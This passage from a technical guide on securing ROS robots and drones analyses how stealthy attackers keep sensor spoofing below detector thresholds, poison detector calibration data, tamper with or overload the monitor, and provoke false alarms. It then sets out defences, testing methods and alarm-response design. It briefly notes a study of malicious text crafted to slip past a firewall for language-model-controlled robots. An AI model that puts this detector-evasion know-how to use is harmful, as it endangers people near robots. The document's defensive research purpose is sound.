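If the residuals are errors in speed and the readings are $\Delta t$ apart, multiplying by $\Delta t$ gives the largest position error over a time $T = n\Delta t$:

$$E \le \tau\,\Delta t + bT.$$

In the earlier example, $b$ was 0.02 m/s, $\tau$ was 0.10 m/s and the robot reported its speed 20 times a second. Over one minute,

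$$E \le 0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 60 = 1.205 \text{ metres}.$$

The threshold contributes only half a centimetre, so lowering $\tau$ would barely help against a slow attack. Lowering $b$ would help more, but avoiding false alarms would then require a more accurate model or a less noisy sensor.

The bound assumes that the model is right on average, that the attacker can replace the whole reading and that no other sensor corrects the position. An attacker who adds 0.02 m/s to genuine readings is easier to detect, because ordinary noise would eventually push the total over the threshold.

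The same calculation for other checks shows that the result depends heavily on what the residual measures. The figures assume invented limits and a robot speed of 0.5 m/s, and they omit the small contribution of $\tau$.

| Check, 20 times a second | Residual that never triggers an alarm | Possible position error after one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, cumulative sum | 0.02 m/s | 1.2 m |
| Speed, limit on single readings | 0.07 m/s | 4.2 m |
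| Turning rate, cumulative sum | 0.02 rad/s | 17 m |
| Position, predicted from the last reported position | 1 cm | 12 m |
| Position, compared with an independent sensor | 1 cm | 1 cm |

The limit on single readings is 0.07 m/s because the door sill in the earlier example caused a residual of 0.06. The error in turning rate is so harmful because it adds up to 69 degrees in a minute, so the robot drives in an increasingly wrong direction. A robot that matches laser scans to a map would normally correct this, unless the attacker had also falsified the scans.

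The last two rows use the same limit, but their errors differ by a factor of 1,200, because the attacker can add another centimetre at every reading unless an independent sensor measures the accumulated error.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) tested attacks of this kind on a water tank. The attacker understated the water level to make the tank overflow. The cumulative sum prevented a spill with a threshold that caused one false alarm about every 170 minutes. A limit on single readings prevented a spill only at very small thresholds, which caused many false alarms.

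### Stealthy attacks on drones and rovers

Dash and colleagues tested how far an attacker could push a robot off course without triggering two detectors. One used the control invariants of Choi and colleagues, and the other compared sensor readings with the predictions of an extended Kalman filter. Both added up errors over a fixed window. The attacker could run code on the vehicle but had no root access and couldn't change the firmware.

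Recordings of five to seven missions were enough to estimate the vehicle's model. The researchers then estimated each detector's window and threshold and kept the attacks within those limits. They tried false sensor readings, short delays in the control software, and false motor signals when a drone changed mode, for instance from cruising to landing. The table gives averages over five missions.

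| Vehicle | Mission length | Deviation from false readings, control invariants only | Deviation from false readings, both detectors | Deviation from mode-change attack, both detectors | Extra time from delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real drone | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m | 6 m | 10 s |
| Real rover | 36 m | 11.2 m | 9 m | Not tested | Over 20 s |
| Simulated drone | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m | 7 m | Over 20 s |
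| Simulated rover | 50 m | 14 m | 11 m | Not tested | Over 30 s |

Running both detectors reduced the deviation only slightly. The real rover still ended up 9 metres off course on a 36-metre mission, far enough for a delivery robot to enter the wrong aisle.

The detectors' loose thresholds explain part of this. The control-invariant detector on the drone allowed an accumulated error of 60 degrees in a two-second window. When the researchers simulated a threshold of 5.6 degrees, taken from another drone, the deviation fell to 4 metres. Tightening the threshold more than tenfold removed less than two thirds of the deviation, and a threshold that tight could cause many false alarms on a noisier vehicle.

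The results for longer missions are harder to interpret. The paper reports a deviation of 30 metres in a 100-metre mission and more than 100 metres in a simulated five-kilometre mission, and describes the growth as almost linear. At the short mission's rate, the deviation would reach 1,500 metres after five kilometres, so the short-mission results shouldn't be scaled up to longer routes.

The models predicted the drone's behavior poorly during mode changes, so an attacker could make larger changes at those times without being detected. On the real drone, the predicted roll angle was up to 11 degrees off when the drone began to land, even without an attack. In simulation, the researchers used this margin to crash a drone on landing. Some attacks with large false values failed because the drone's hardware fail-safe forced it to land. This supports keeping a simple safety mechanism separate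 from the software that an attacker might control.

Sabouri notes that the 97% to 99% accuracy of published traffic detectors depends on fairly steady traffic, whereas a four-legged robot's network traffic changes with its gait and the terrain. A single baseline would cause false alarms at each change. An adaptive baseline takes time to adjust, but when a robot trots at two cycles a second, the alarm must come within a fraction of a 500-millisecond cycle.

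### What later detectors changed

Dash and colleagues suggested a separate threshold for each mode and windows of varying length, but did not test either. The delivery robot could have a tight threshold for steady driving and a looser one for the second after it leaves a dock. The monitor would have to confirm the mode independently, or an attacker could report a false mode to get the looser threshold.

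SAVIOR's cumulative sum and nonlinear model addressed the same weaknesses soon afterwards, apparently as parallel work. Quinonez and colleagues designed stealthy attacks against SAVIOR, their own detector, and against earlier ones. They report that an attack could crash a drone protected by a linear model without raising an alarm, while SAVIOR was more resilient. SAVIOR needs at least one combination of sensor and actuator that reveals the attack, so it can't detect an attacker who controls them all.

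According to *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants*, the dissertation behind SAVIOR, the cumulative sum detects attacks that add a small deviation over time. It can do so only when the deviation exceeds the allowance $b$.

Comparing sensors can reduce that remaining error. *Shared Reality* (Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues, 2021) describes a ROS system that checks whether different sensors are measuring the same physical surroundings. The paper reports that the system protected a vehicle during several autonomous tasks with little overhead.

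### Poisoned training data

A detector that learns from recordings can learn to accept an attack. If a rogue node is active during the recording, it can end up on the list of permitted nodes, its messages may widen the timing limits, and a classifier may learn to label its traffic as normal.

A small amount of attack traffic in the data used to set a classifier's threshold may let similar attacks pass later. Suppose an administrator sets the threshold so that only one in 1,000 windows of supposedly normal traffic exceeds it. In an hour of one-second windows, about four seconds of high-scoring attack traffic would be enough to determine the threshold.

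The cumulative sum has the same weakness, because the administrator chooses $b$ from the residuals in normal driving. If the administrator sets $b$ to twice the average residual and an attacker raises that average from 0.01 to 0.03 m/s during calibration, the position error can grow by 3.6 metres a minute instead of 1.2.

There is little evidence on how deliberate poisoning affects ROS detectors. The closest result is from Boone and Afghah, who found that standard detectors had poor accuracy when trained on mixed data. That data consisted mostly of attacks, so the result doesn't show what a small, carefully chosen amount of attack data would do.

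A defender can reduce the risk in several ways:

- Record normal operation on an isolated network, with freshly installed software.
- Calculate the limits separately for each day and investigate any day that gives much looser ones.
- Store the original recording where the robot's software can't change it.
- If a detector keeps learning, require a person to approve large changes and compare the current limits with the original ones. Otherwise an attacker could move the baseline in many small steps.

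### Attacks on the monitor

The threat model for RIPS allows an attacker to take over legitimate nodes, but not the RIPS node. But RIPS is an ordinary ROS 2 participant and offers services for changing its settings. Its two programs communicate through a local socket, and the engine reads its rules from a file and accepts signals from other programs. Malicious code running under the same user account as RIPS might be able to reach all of these.

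Running the monitor on its own computer removes most of this exposure. If that isn't practical, the monitor should at least have its own user account, with rules that no other account can change and SROS2 permissions that prevent other nodes from calling its services. For checks inside a vehicle's control software, Quinonez and colleagues recommend placing them in the kernel or the firmware, assuming the attacker can't change either.

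A stopped monitor raises no alarms, which can look like normal operation. The monitor should therefore send a regular authenticated heartbeat while it runs, and a separate component should slow the robot if the heartbeat stops. But a heartbeat shows only that the program is running. A better test is to send a harmless marked message at random times and measure how long the monitor takes to report it. This would also reveal an overload, such as the one that slowed RIPS when it read nearly all topics.

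An attacker can also leave the monitor running and provoke false alarms until staff ignore it or switch it off.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

If an attacker always stays below the detection threshold, every detector scores zero on the usual measure, the share of attacks caught. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how much damage an undetected attack can do per unit of time and compare it with the average time between false alarms. A better detector permits less damage at the same false alarm rate.

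In the first tests on their water-treatment testbed, a linear model with the cumulative sum detected every attack on the water's acidity. An attacker who knew the model and the threshold could still bring the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the plant, in less than three minutes without raising an alarm. With a more detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes.

Learned detectors can have the same problem. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) reports that small changes to attack messages cut the detection rate by up to 85% in tests on recorded car-network traffic. The drop was much smaller when the attacker lacked full knowledge of the detector. Some altered messages also became so similar to genuine ones that they may no longer have had the intended effect, but the researchers couldn't check this without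 a car.

Few ROS studies include an adaptive attacker. Among detectors of false sensor data, SAVIOR is the clearest case. *Shared Reality* also targets stealthy attacks. The 2026 study *RIPA* considers an attacker who knows the rules of a firewall for robots controlled by language models and words malicious text to get past them. Shen and colleagues came close to testing an adaptive attacker by making their forged arm reports realistic enough to pass four checks. None of the graph, timing or traffic detectors in the earlier sections, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have had a comparable test.

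An administrator could test the delivery robot's monitor as follows:

1. **Define the attacker's knowledge and access.** Start with an attacker who knows every rule and threshold and controls one node. Then repeat the test with control of more nodes or sensors.
2. **Choose a physical measure of harm**, such as metres off the route or the number of camera frames leaked.
3. **Fix the thresholds and search in simulation for the greatest harm that raises no alarm.** Include start-up, docking and other mode changes as well as steady driving.
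4. **Repeat the search whenever a threshold changes.** The old attack may now trigger an alarm while a slightly different one does not.
5. **Confirm the worst cases on the real robot**, at low speed in a closed area and with an independent emergency stop.
6. **Report the harm together with the time between false alarms.** For the speed check above, the harm would be 1.2 metres of position error a minute, and the time between false alarms would come from normal driving with the same values of $b$ and $\tau$.

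## Setting the alarm threshold and the robot's response

After measuring a detector's errors, the administrator must decide how many false alarms are acceptable and how the robot should respond to an alarm. These decisions depend on each other. A detector that raises a false alarm every ten minutes may be fine if its alarms are only logged, but not if each one stops the robot.

### From a false positive rate to alarms per hour

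If a detector makes $r$ decisions a second and wrongly flags a share $F$ of normal observations, it raises on average

$$3600 \times r \times F$$

false alarms an hour. The table applies the formula to ROSPaCe's normal rate of about 190 data points a second and to two slower detectors. These are estimates that Puccetti and colleagues did not publish, and they count every false flag as a separate alarm.

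| False positive rate | 190 decisions a second | 20 decisions a second | 1 decision a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2 a second | 1 every 5 seconds | 36 an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 a minute | 7 an hour | 1 every 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 1.5 hours | 1 every 14 hours | 1 every 12 days |

The threshold is easier to set by starting from the number of false alarms that staff will accept. One false alarm per eight-hour shift allows a false positive rate of 1 in 28,800 for a detector that decides once a second, but only 1 in 5.5 million for one that decides 190 times a second.

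If false alarms are independent, 24 hours of normal driving without one is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that they average at most one per eight-hour shift. The testing time needed doesn't depend on how often the detector makes a decision.

### Requiring several flags in a row

The detector can wait for $k$ flags in a row before it raises an alarm. If it flags each observation independently with probability $p$, the average number of observations until the first such run is

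$$N_k = \frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}.$$

During normal driving, $p$ is the false positive rate. During an attack, it is the share of attack observations that the detector flags. The next table is for 20 decisions a second and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Flags required | Mean time between false alarms | Mean delay if the detector flags 90% of attack observations | Mean delay if it flags 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
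| 1 | 5 seconds | 0.06 s | 0.10 s |
| 2 | 8 minutes | 0.12 s | 0.30 s |
| 3 | 14 hours | 0.19 s | 0.70 s |
| 4 | 58 days | 0.26 s | 1.5 s |

Requiring three flags in a row makes an unusable detector usable and delays the alarm by only a fraction of a second. But real false positives tend to cluster. If they occurred at the same 1% rate but in bursts of ten, there would be 72 bursts an hour. Each would trigger an alarm, so the robot would have a false alarm every 50 seconds instead of every 14 hours.

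The detector would have to require 11 flags in a row to ignore those bursts. The mean delay would then be 1.1 seconds if the detector flags 90% of attack observations, and more than three minutes if it flags 50%. The administrator should therefore count the runs of flags in recordings of normal driving before choosing $k$.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks on any one robot are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. This is the base-rate problem, which Axelsson described for computer intrusion detection in 2000. If a share $\pi$ of observations come from attacks and the detector has recall $R$, the probability that a flagged observation comes from an attack is

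$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot drives for 2,000 hours a year, which is 7.2 million one-second windows, and an attacker interferes with it once, for 20 seconds. A detector with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about 20 attack windows and 7,200 normal ones, so about one flag in 365 marks a real attack. Perfect recall would barely change this ratio, while a tenfold lower false positive rate would raise it to about one in 37.

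Precision measured on a dataset full of attacks is a poor predictor of precision in use. Puccetti and colleagues report a precision of 99.8% for XGBoost on shuffled ROSPaCe data, 78% of which comes from attacks. If only one data point in 1,000 came from an attack, the same recall and corrected false positive rate would give a precision of about 14%.

Adding a second detector and requiring both to agree can reduce false alarms if the two use different evidence. If a timing test and a physical check each have a false positive rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, both wrongly flag the same second about seven times a year. But some causes affect both detectors, as when a poor Wi-Fi link could delay commands and also make the robot's motion depart from the prediction. The system also misses every attack that either detector misses.

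### Matching the response to the evidence

Mostly false alarms can still justify a response if the response is cheap. Let $C$ be the cost of responding needlessly and $B$ the net benefit of responding to a real attack. A response is worthwhile on average if the probability $p$ that the alarm is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a needless stop costs $5 in lost work and stopping a real attack saves $50,000, the robot should stop even if only one alarm in 10,000 is real. The detector above would meet this threshold, since it would raise 7,200 false alarms a year for one real attack. But those alarms would stop the robot 3.6 times an hour, and staff would probably switch the detector off, so the cost of a needless stop has to include that risk.

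The table lists responses for the delivery robot in rough order of cost.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect during a real attack | Reasonable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Storage and review time | None at the time, but helps the investigation | A single flag |
| Alert a person | A few minutes of attention | Depends on how quickly the person acts | A short run of flags |
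| Limit the speed | A slower delivery | Shortens the distance travelled and softens a collision | A short run of flags on a command or sensor topic |
| Drop a topic | Loss of the functions that use it | Ends a leak or blocks false messages on that topic | A breach of a rule about that topic |
| Switch to a restricted mode | Loss of several functions until a reset | Keeps the robot out of sensitive areas or disables its camera | A clear rule breach, or agreement between two detectors |
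| Stop | A blocked aisle and a visit from staff | Ends the robot's own movement | Strong evidence, or immediate danger to a person |

The order can change with the topic. Dropping the camera feed has little effect on a robot that navigates by laser, but dropping all velocity commands stops the robot, because the wheel controller brakes once its timeout expires.

Limiting the robot's speed is often the best automatic response to weak evidence, but a detector's accuracy doesn't show how well the speed limit works. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) uses more direct measures, including the robot's position error, the longest unbroken attack and the share of camera images taken at an unsafe speed. The study simulated detectors that caught between 50% and 95% of attacks, with false positive rates from 50% down to 5%. It drew each detection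 result at random, so the false alarms would not have clustered as they do on a real robot.

### A false stop on a vehicle, an arm and a drone

The same false alarm can be a nuisance on one robot and an accident on another.

| Robot | Likely effect of a needless stop | Better first response |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicle | Delays other vehicles; may block a fire exit or shift its load | Slow down, clear the doorway or crossing, then stop |
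| Industrial arm | Spoils the part and halts the production line; may drop the part if the gripper loses power | Slow down and hold position with the gripper closed |
| Surgical arm | Interrupts the operation with an instrument inside the patient | Hold still, alert the surgeon and allow manual withdrawal |
| Drone in flight | Falls if the motors stop; may land somewhere dangerous | Hover or return by using sensors that the alarm doesn't implicate |

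A warehouse vehicle on a flat floor can usually have a low threshold for stopping, because standing still is close to its safest state. An arm's response must distinguish between holding still under power and cutting the power. Holding still becomes unsafe if a patient moves or the arm is pressing on somebody.

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) warn in *SpecGuard* that an emergency landing may bring a drone down in a hazardous area or let the attacker capture it. A drone therefore needs stronger evidence before it abandons a flight, or a way to keep flying safely while the evidence is uncertain.

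### Graded responses with System Modes

System Modes, the add-on behind the RIPS alert levels, changes the settings of many nodes at once. Nordmann, Lange and Martín Rico (*System Modes*) built it on the ROS 2 lifecycle, which lets a manager program activate or deactivate a running node. A mode is a variant of the active state. For one node, it specifies parameter values such as the top speed. For a group, it specifies which nodes are active and which mode each should run in.

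The developer writes the modes in a text file. This shortened example for the delivery robot follows the format in the paper, with the paper's speeds for a TIAGo:

```
delivery_robot:
  type: system
  parts:
    controller
    camera
  modes:
    __DEFAULT__:
      controller: active.__DEFAULT__
      camera: active
    ALERT:
      controller: active.SLOW
      camera: active
    COMPROMISED:
      controller: active.SLOW
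      camera: inactive
controller:
  type: node
  modes:
    __DEFAULT__:
      max_vel_x: 0.4
    SLOW:
      max_vel_x: 0.1
```

When RIPS raises the level to `ALERT`, a program called the mode manager switches the controller to `SLOW` and lowers its top speed from 0.4 to 0.1 m/s. At `COMPROMISED`, it also deactivates the camera.

The mode manager also reads the nodes' states and parameters to infer which mode the robot is actually in. If that mode differs from the requested one, the manager can follow a rule for that situation or try to restore the requested mode. An attacker who raises `max_vel_x` through a service call would create a mismatch that the manager might correct. The manager wouldn't detect a hijacked controller that reports 0.1 m/s but drives faster.

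Nordmann and colleagues tested the modes on a TIAGo robot, using faults rather than attacks. When the laser scanner failed, the robot switched on a node that produced substitute scans from its depth camera. The camera covered only 58 degrees instead of the laser's 360, so the new mode also reduced the robot's speed and made the localisation software rely more on wheel odometry. The same change could keep a robot working after an alarm about spoofed laser data.

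In a sample configuration by Martín and colleagues, the `ALERT` level deactivates a node that appears to forward camera images and activates map-filter nodes, which Nav2 can use to mark areas as forbidden. The planner and the node for velocity commands keep running. In the TIAGo navigation experiment, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues also made the response depend on the robot's position. Under `COMPROMISED`, the robot was barred from the restricted zone, or immobilised if it was already inside.

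Deactivating only the Nav2 controller does not stop the robot securely, because a rogue node can still publish directly to the wheel controller. The `HALT` level should therefore act on the wheel controller or the motor supply. SROS2 permissions must also restrict access to the mode manager's services, since an attacker could otherwise switch the robot back to normal.

ROS Index's *ROS 2 System Modes* describes the system modes package as unmaintained and not ready for production use, and warns that mode inference doesn't work as intended with nodes that lack a lifecycle. On a new robot, it may be safer to implement modes without this package. RIPS runs a shell script whenever it enters or leaves an alert level, and these scripts could set parameters and deactivate nodes through standard ROS 2 services.

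The administrator also has to decide how long each restriction lasts. Suppose false alarms arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$ and each one keeps the robot slow for the next $T$ seconds. The robot is then slow for a share $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of the time. With one false alarm a minute and $T$ = 30 seconds, this share is 39%, and the average top speed falls from 0.4 to 0.28 m/s. With one false alarm an hour, the share is less than 1%.

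### How far the robot travels before it stops

If detection takes $t_d$ and the response takes $t_r$, a robot that drives at speed $v$ and brakes at a rate $a$ travels

$$d = v\,(t_d + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

from the start of the attack until it stops. Braking at 1 m/s² would add 1.13 metres to the 1.25 that the TIAGo could travel at 1.5 m/s during the 0.832-second RIPS response.

| Detection plus response | Distance at 0.3 m/s | Distance at 1.0 m/s | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
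|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.08 m | 0.60 m | 1.28 m |
| 0.832 s | 0.29 m | 1.33 m | 2.37 m |
| 2 s | 0.65 m | 2.50 m | 4.13 m |
| 10 s | 3.05 m | 10.50 m | 16.13 m |

The calculation should use the highest speed the attacker can command, not the robot's speed when the attack begins. It should also use the slowest measured response rather than the average.

Turning the formula around gives the latest useful alarm. If a person stands at a distance $D$, the robot has to begin braking within

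$$t_{max} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

At two metres, $t_{max}$ is 6.5 seconds for a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, 1.5 seconds at 1.0 m/s and 0.58 seconds at 1.5 m/s. The average RIPS response would therefore be too late at the highest speed. At one metre and 1.5 m/s, $t_{max}$ is negative, so no alarm can prevent the collision. The robot needs a lower speed limit or an enforcer that blocks the command before the robot acts on it.

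A late alarm may still reduce the harm. If a robot moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person two metres away begins to brake after one second, it reaches them at 1.1 m/s, with 44% less kinetic energy than if it had not braked. A late alarm about leaked camera images cannot recover the frames already sent.

Responding in two stages can reduce the distance a robot travels before stopping by more than a faster detector can. Suppose the detector raises a first flag after 0.1 seconds but a high-confidence alarm only after 1.5 seconds. A robot that keeps driving at 1.5 m/s until the alarm travels 3.4 metres before it stops. If it slows to 0.3 m/s at the first flag and stops at the alarm, it travels 1.3 metres. A false first flag only makes the robot drive slowly for a few seconds.

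Some robots can't reach safety just by braking. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) models the robot's task as a set of states. It requires every state where an attack can be detected to have a route to a safe region that avoids vulnerable states. If the delivery robot detects an attack halfway through a fire door, it has to clear the door before it stops. Under this requirement, an alarm is too late once no safe route remains, even if the robot could still brake.

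### Continuing the task after an alarm

Recovery methods keep a robot moving by replacing the data or controller that an attack has affected. Most of the evidence comes from sensor attacks on drones and rovers.

PID-Piper (2021) runs a neural network beside the autopilot's normal controller. Both calculate the steering and attitude signals for the motors. When the accumulated difference between their outputs exceeds a threshold, the vehicle follows the network until the difference has almost disappeared. The network's developers removed the inputs that fluctuate most under attack, leaving 24 of the original 44.

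With PID-Piper, 83% of attacked missions on three real and three simulated vehicles ended within ten metres of the destination. None of the remaining missions ended in a crash or stall. An earlier method that replaced sensor readings with software estimates succeeded in 13% of missions and crashed or stalled in 37%. PID-Piper never started a recovery in tests without attacks, and it used about 7% more processor time. The ten-metre tolerance suits satellite positioning outdoors but is far too loose for a warehouse.

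*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2022) added a diagnosis step that identifies the attacked sensors, so the vehicle can recover from attacks on several sensors and keep using the others.

A recovery method needs to keep the vehicle within its permitted area and altitude as well as prevent a crash. In one SpecGuard experiment, a drone flying in a circle received false satellite positions. An earlier recovery method kept it in the air but let it leave its permitted area. After an attack on the gyroscope, the same method let the drone sink to 15 metres, below its 25-metre minimum.

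SpecGuard trains a controller to respect such limits. It expresses each limit as a formal rule and rewards the controller according to how well it complies, so the controller can learn to turn before reaching a boundary. During training and recovery, the system also estimates the vehicle's state from earlier data to reduce the effect of false readings. The controller can run all the time or take over only after an alarm. The alarm-triggered version learned four times faster and returned vehicles to a safe state three times faster.

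| Method | Successful recoveries | Behaviour without attacks | Extra processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID-Piper | 83%, no crashes or stalls | No needless recoveries | About 7% |
| SpecGuard | 92%, no crashes or stalls | No breaches of mission limits | Up to 15% on real vehicles |

The success rates are not directly comparable, but in its developers' own comparison SpecGuard recovered about twice as often as earlier methods. It also prevented breaches of the mission limits in 87.5% of attacks. No breaches occurred in normal operation, which suggests that a needless takeover would do little harm. How often needless takeovers happen depends on the detector that triggers them.

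SpecGuard's threat model covers physical attacks on one sensor at a time and assumes that the controller runs in a protected part of the system. It excludes attacks on software and communications. A ROS robot with a rogue node would therefore need another defence before operators could rely on a recovery controller's commands reaching the motors.

More recent work addresses some of these gaps:

- *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) replaces attacked sensors with predictions from a physical model. Using the remaining genuine sensors as well worked slightly better than the predictions alone. The paper notes that earlier methods need someone to choose safe destinations before the mission, and that an AI recovery controller may itself be open to manipulated inputs.
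- *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) treats each alert as uncertain evidence about which sensors are false, which suits a detector whose alarms are mostly wrong. It did much better than standard estimators in long attacks and attacks on several sensors, but only in a simulation of a cart that balances a pole.
- *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies false satellite positions that shift a whole swarm together. Drones with an independent position reference help to correct the others. In one test, the attack moved the reported positions by up to 3.6 metres over 400 seconds, and recovery kept the error near 0.5 metres.

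None of these results shows how a ROS 2 warehouse robot would recover from injected commands. The TIAGo's substitute laser mode is a simpler starting point for such a robot.

### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker who knows the rules can use the monitor to disable the robot. Under the RIPS camera rule, one extra subscriber switches the camera off until a person resets the alert level. Under the example file that counts returns from `ALERT`, a node that joins and leaves six times can push the robot to `COMPROMISED`, perhaps in less than a minute.

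Strict SROS2 settings make it harder to trigger alarms deliberately, because a stranger's laptop can't join the graph. A hijacked node can still misbehave to set one off, and an attacker could trigger some alarms without credentials, for example by jamming the Wi-Fi to cause a timing alarm or shining a light at the laser scanner to create a large residual. If a RIPS rule halts the robot on a Snort alert, a single forged packet that matches a Snort signature might be enough to stop it.

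Responses that disrupt the robot's work should therefore depend on evidence that is hard to fake. A Snort alert alone could trigger a log entry or a firewall rule, while stopping the robot could also require an authenticated breach of a graph rule or a dangerous command. Where possible, the response should affect only the suspicious node or topic. If RIPS blocked the extra camera subscriber instead of switching off the camera, the attacker would gain nothing by provoking the alarm.

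A limit on the number of automatic stops is risky. If the monitor ignored all alarms after the fifth in an hour, an attacker could provoke five and then begin the real attack. A better rule would keep the robot in slow mode after repeated alarms and call a person. The attacker could still make a 40-metre trip take 400 seconds instead of 100, but the robot would not stop completely or return to full speed without protection. In a fleet, an alarm on one robot shouldn't stop the others unless there is separate evidence of a problem on them.

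These measures can't guarantee that the robot stays available, because an attacker who can jam its network may be able to stop it even if it has no monitor. Provoking alarms adds most to the danger when it is easier than jamming, or when the automatic response is itself harmful, such as a drone landing where the attacker is waiting.
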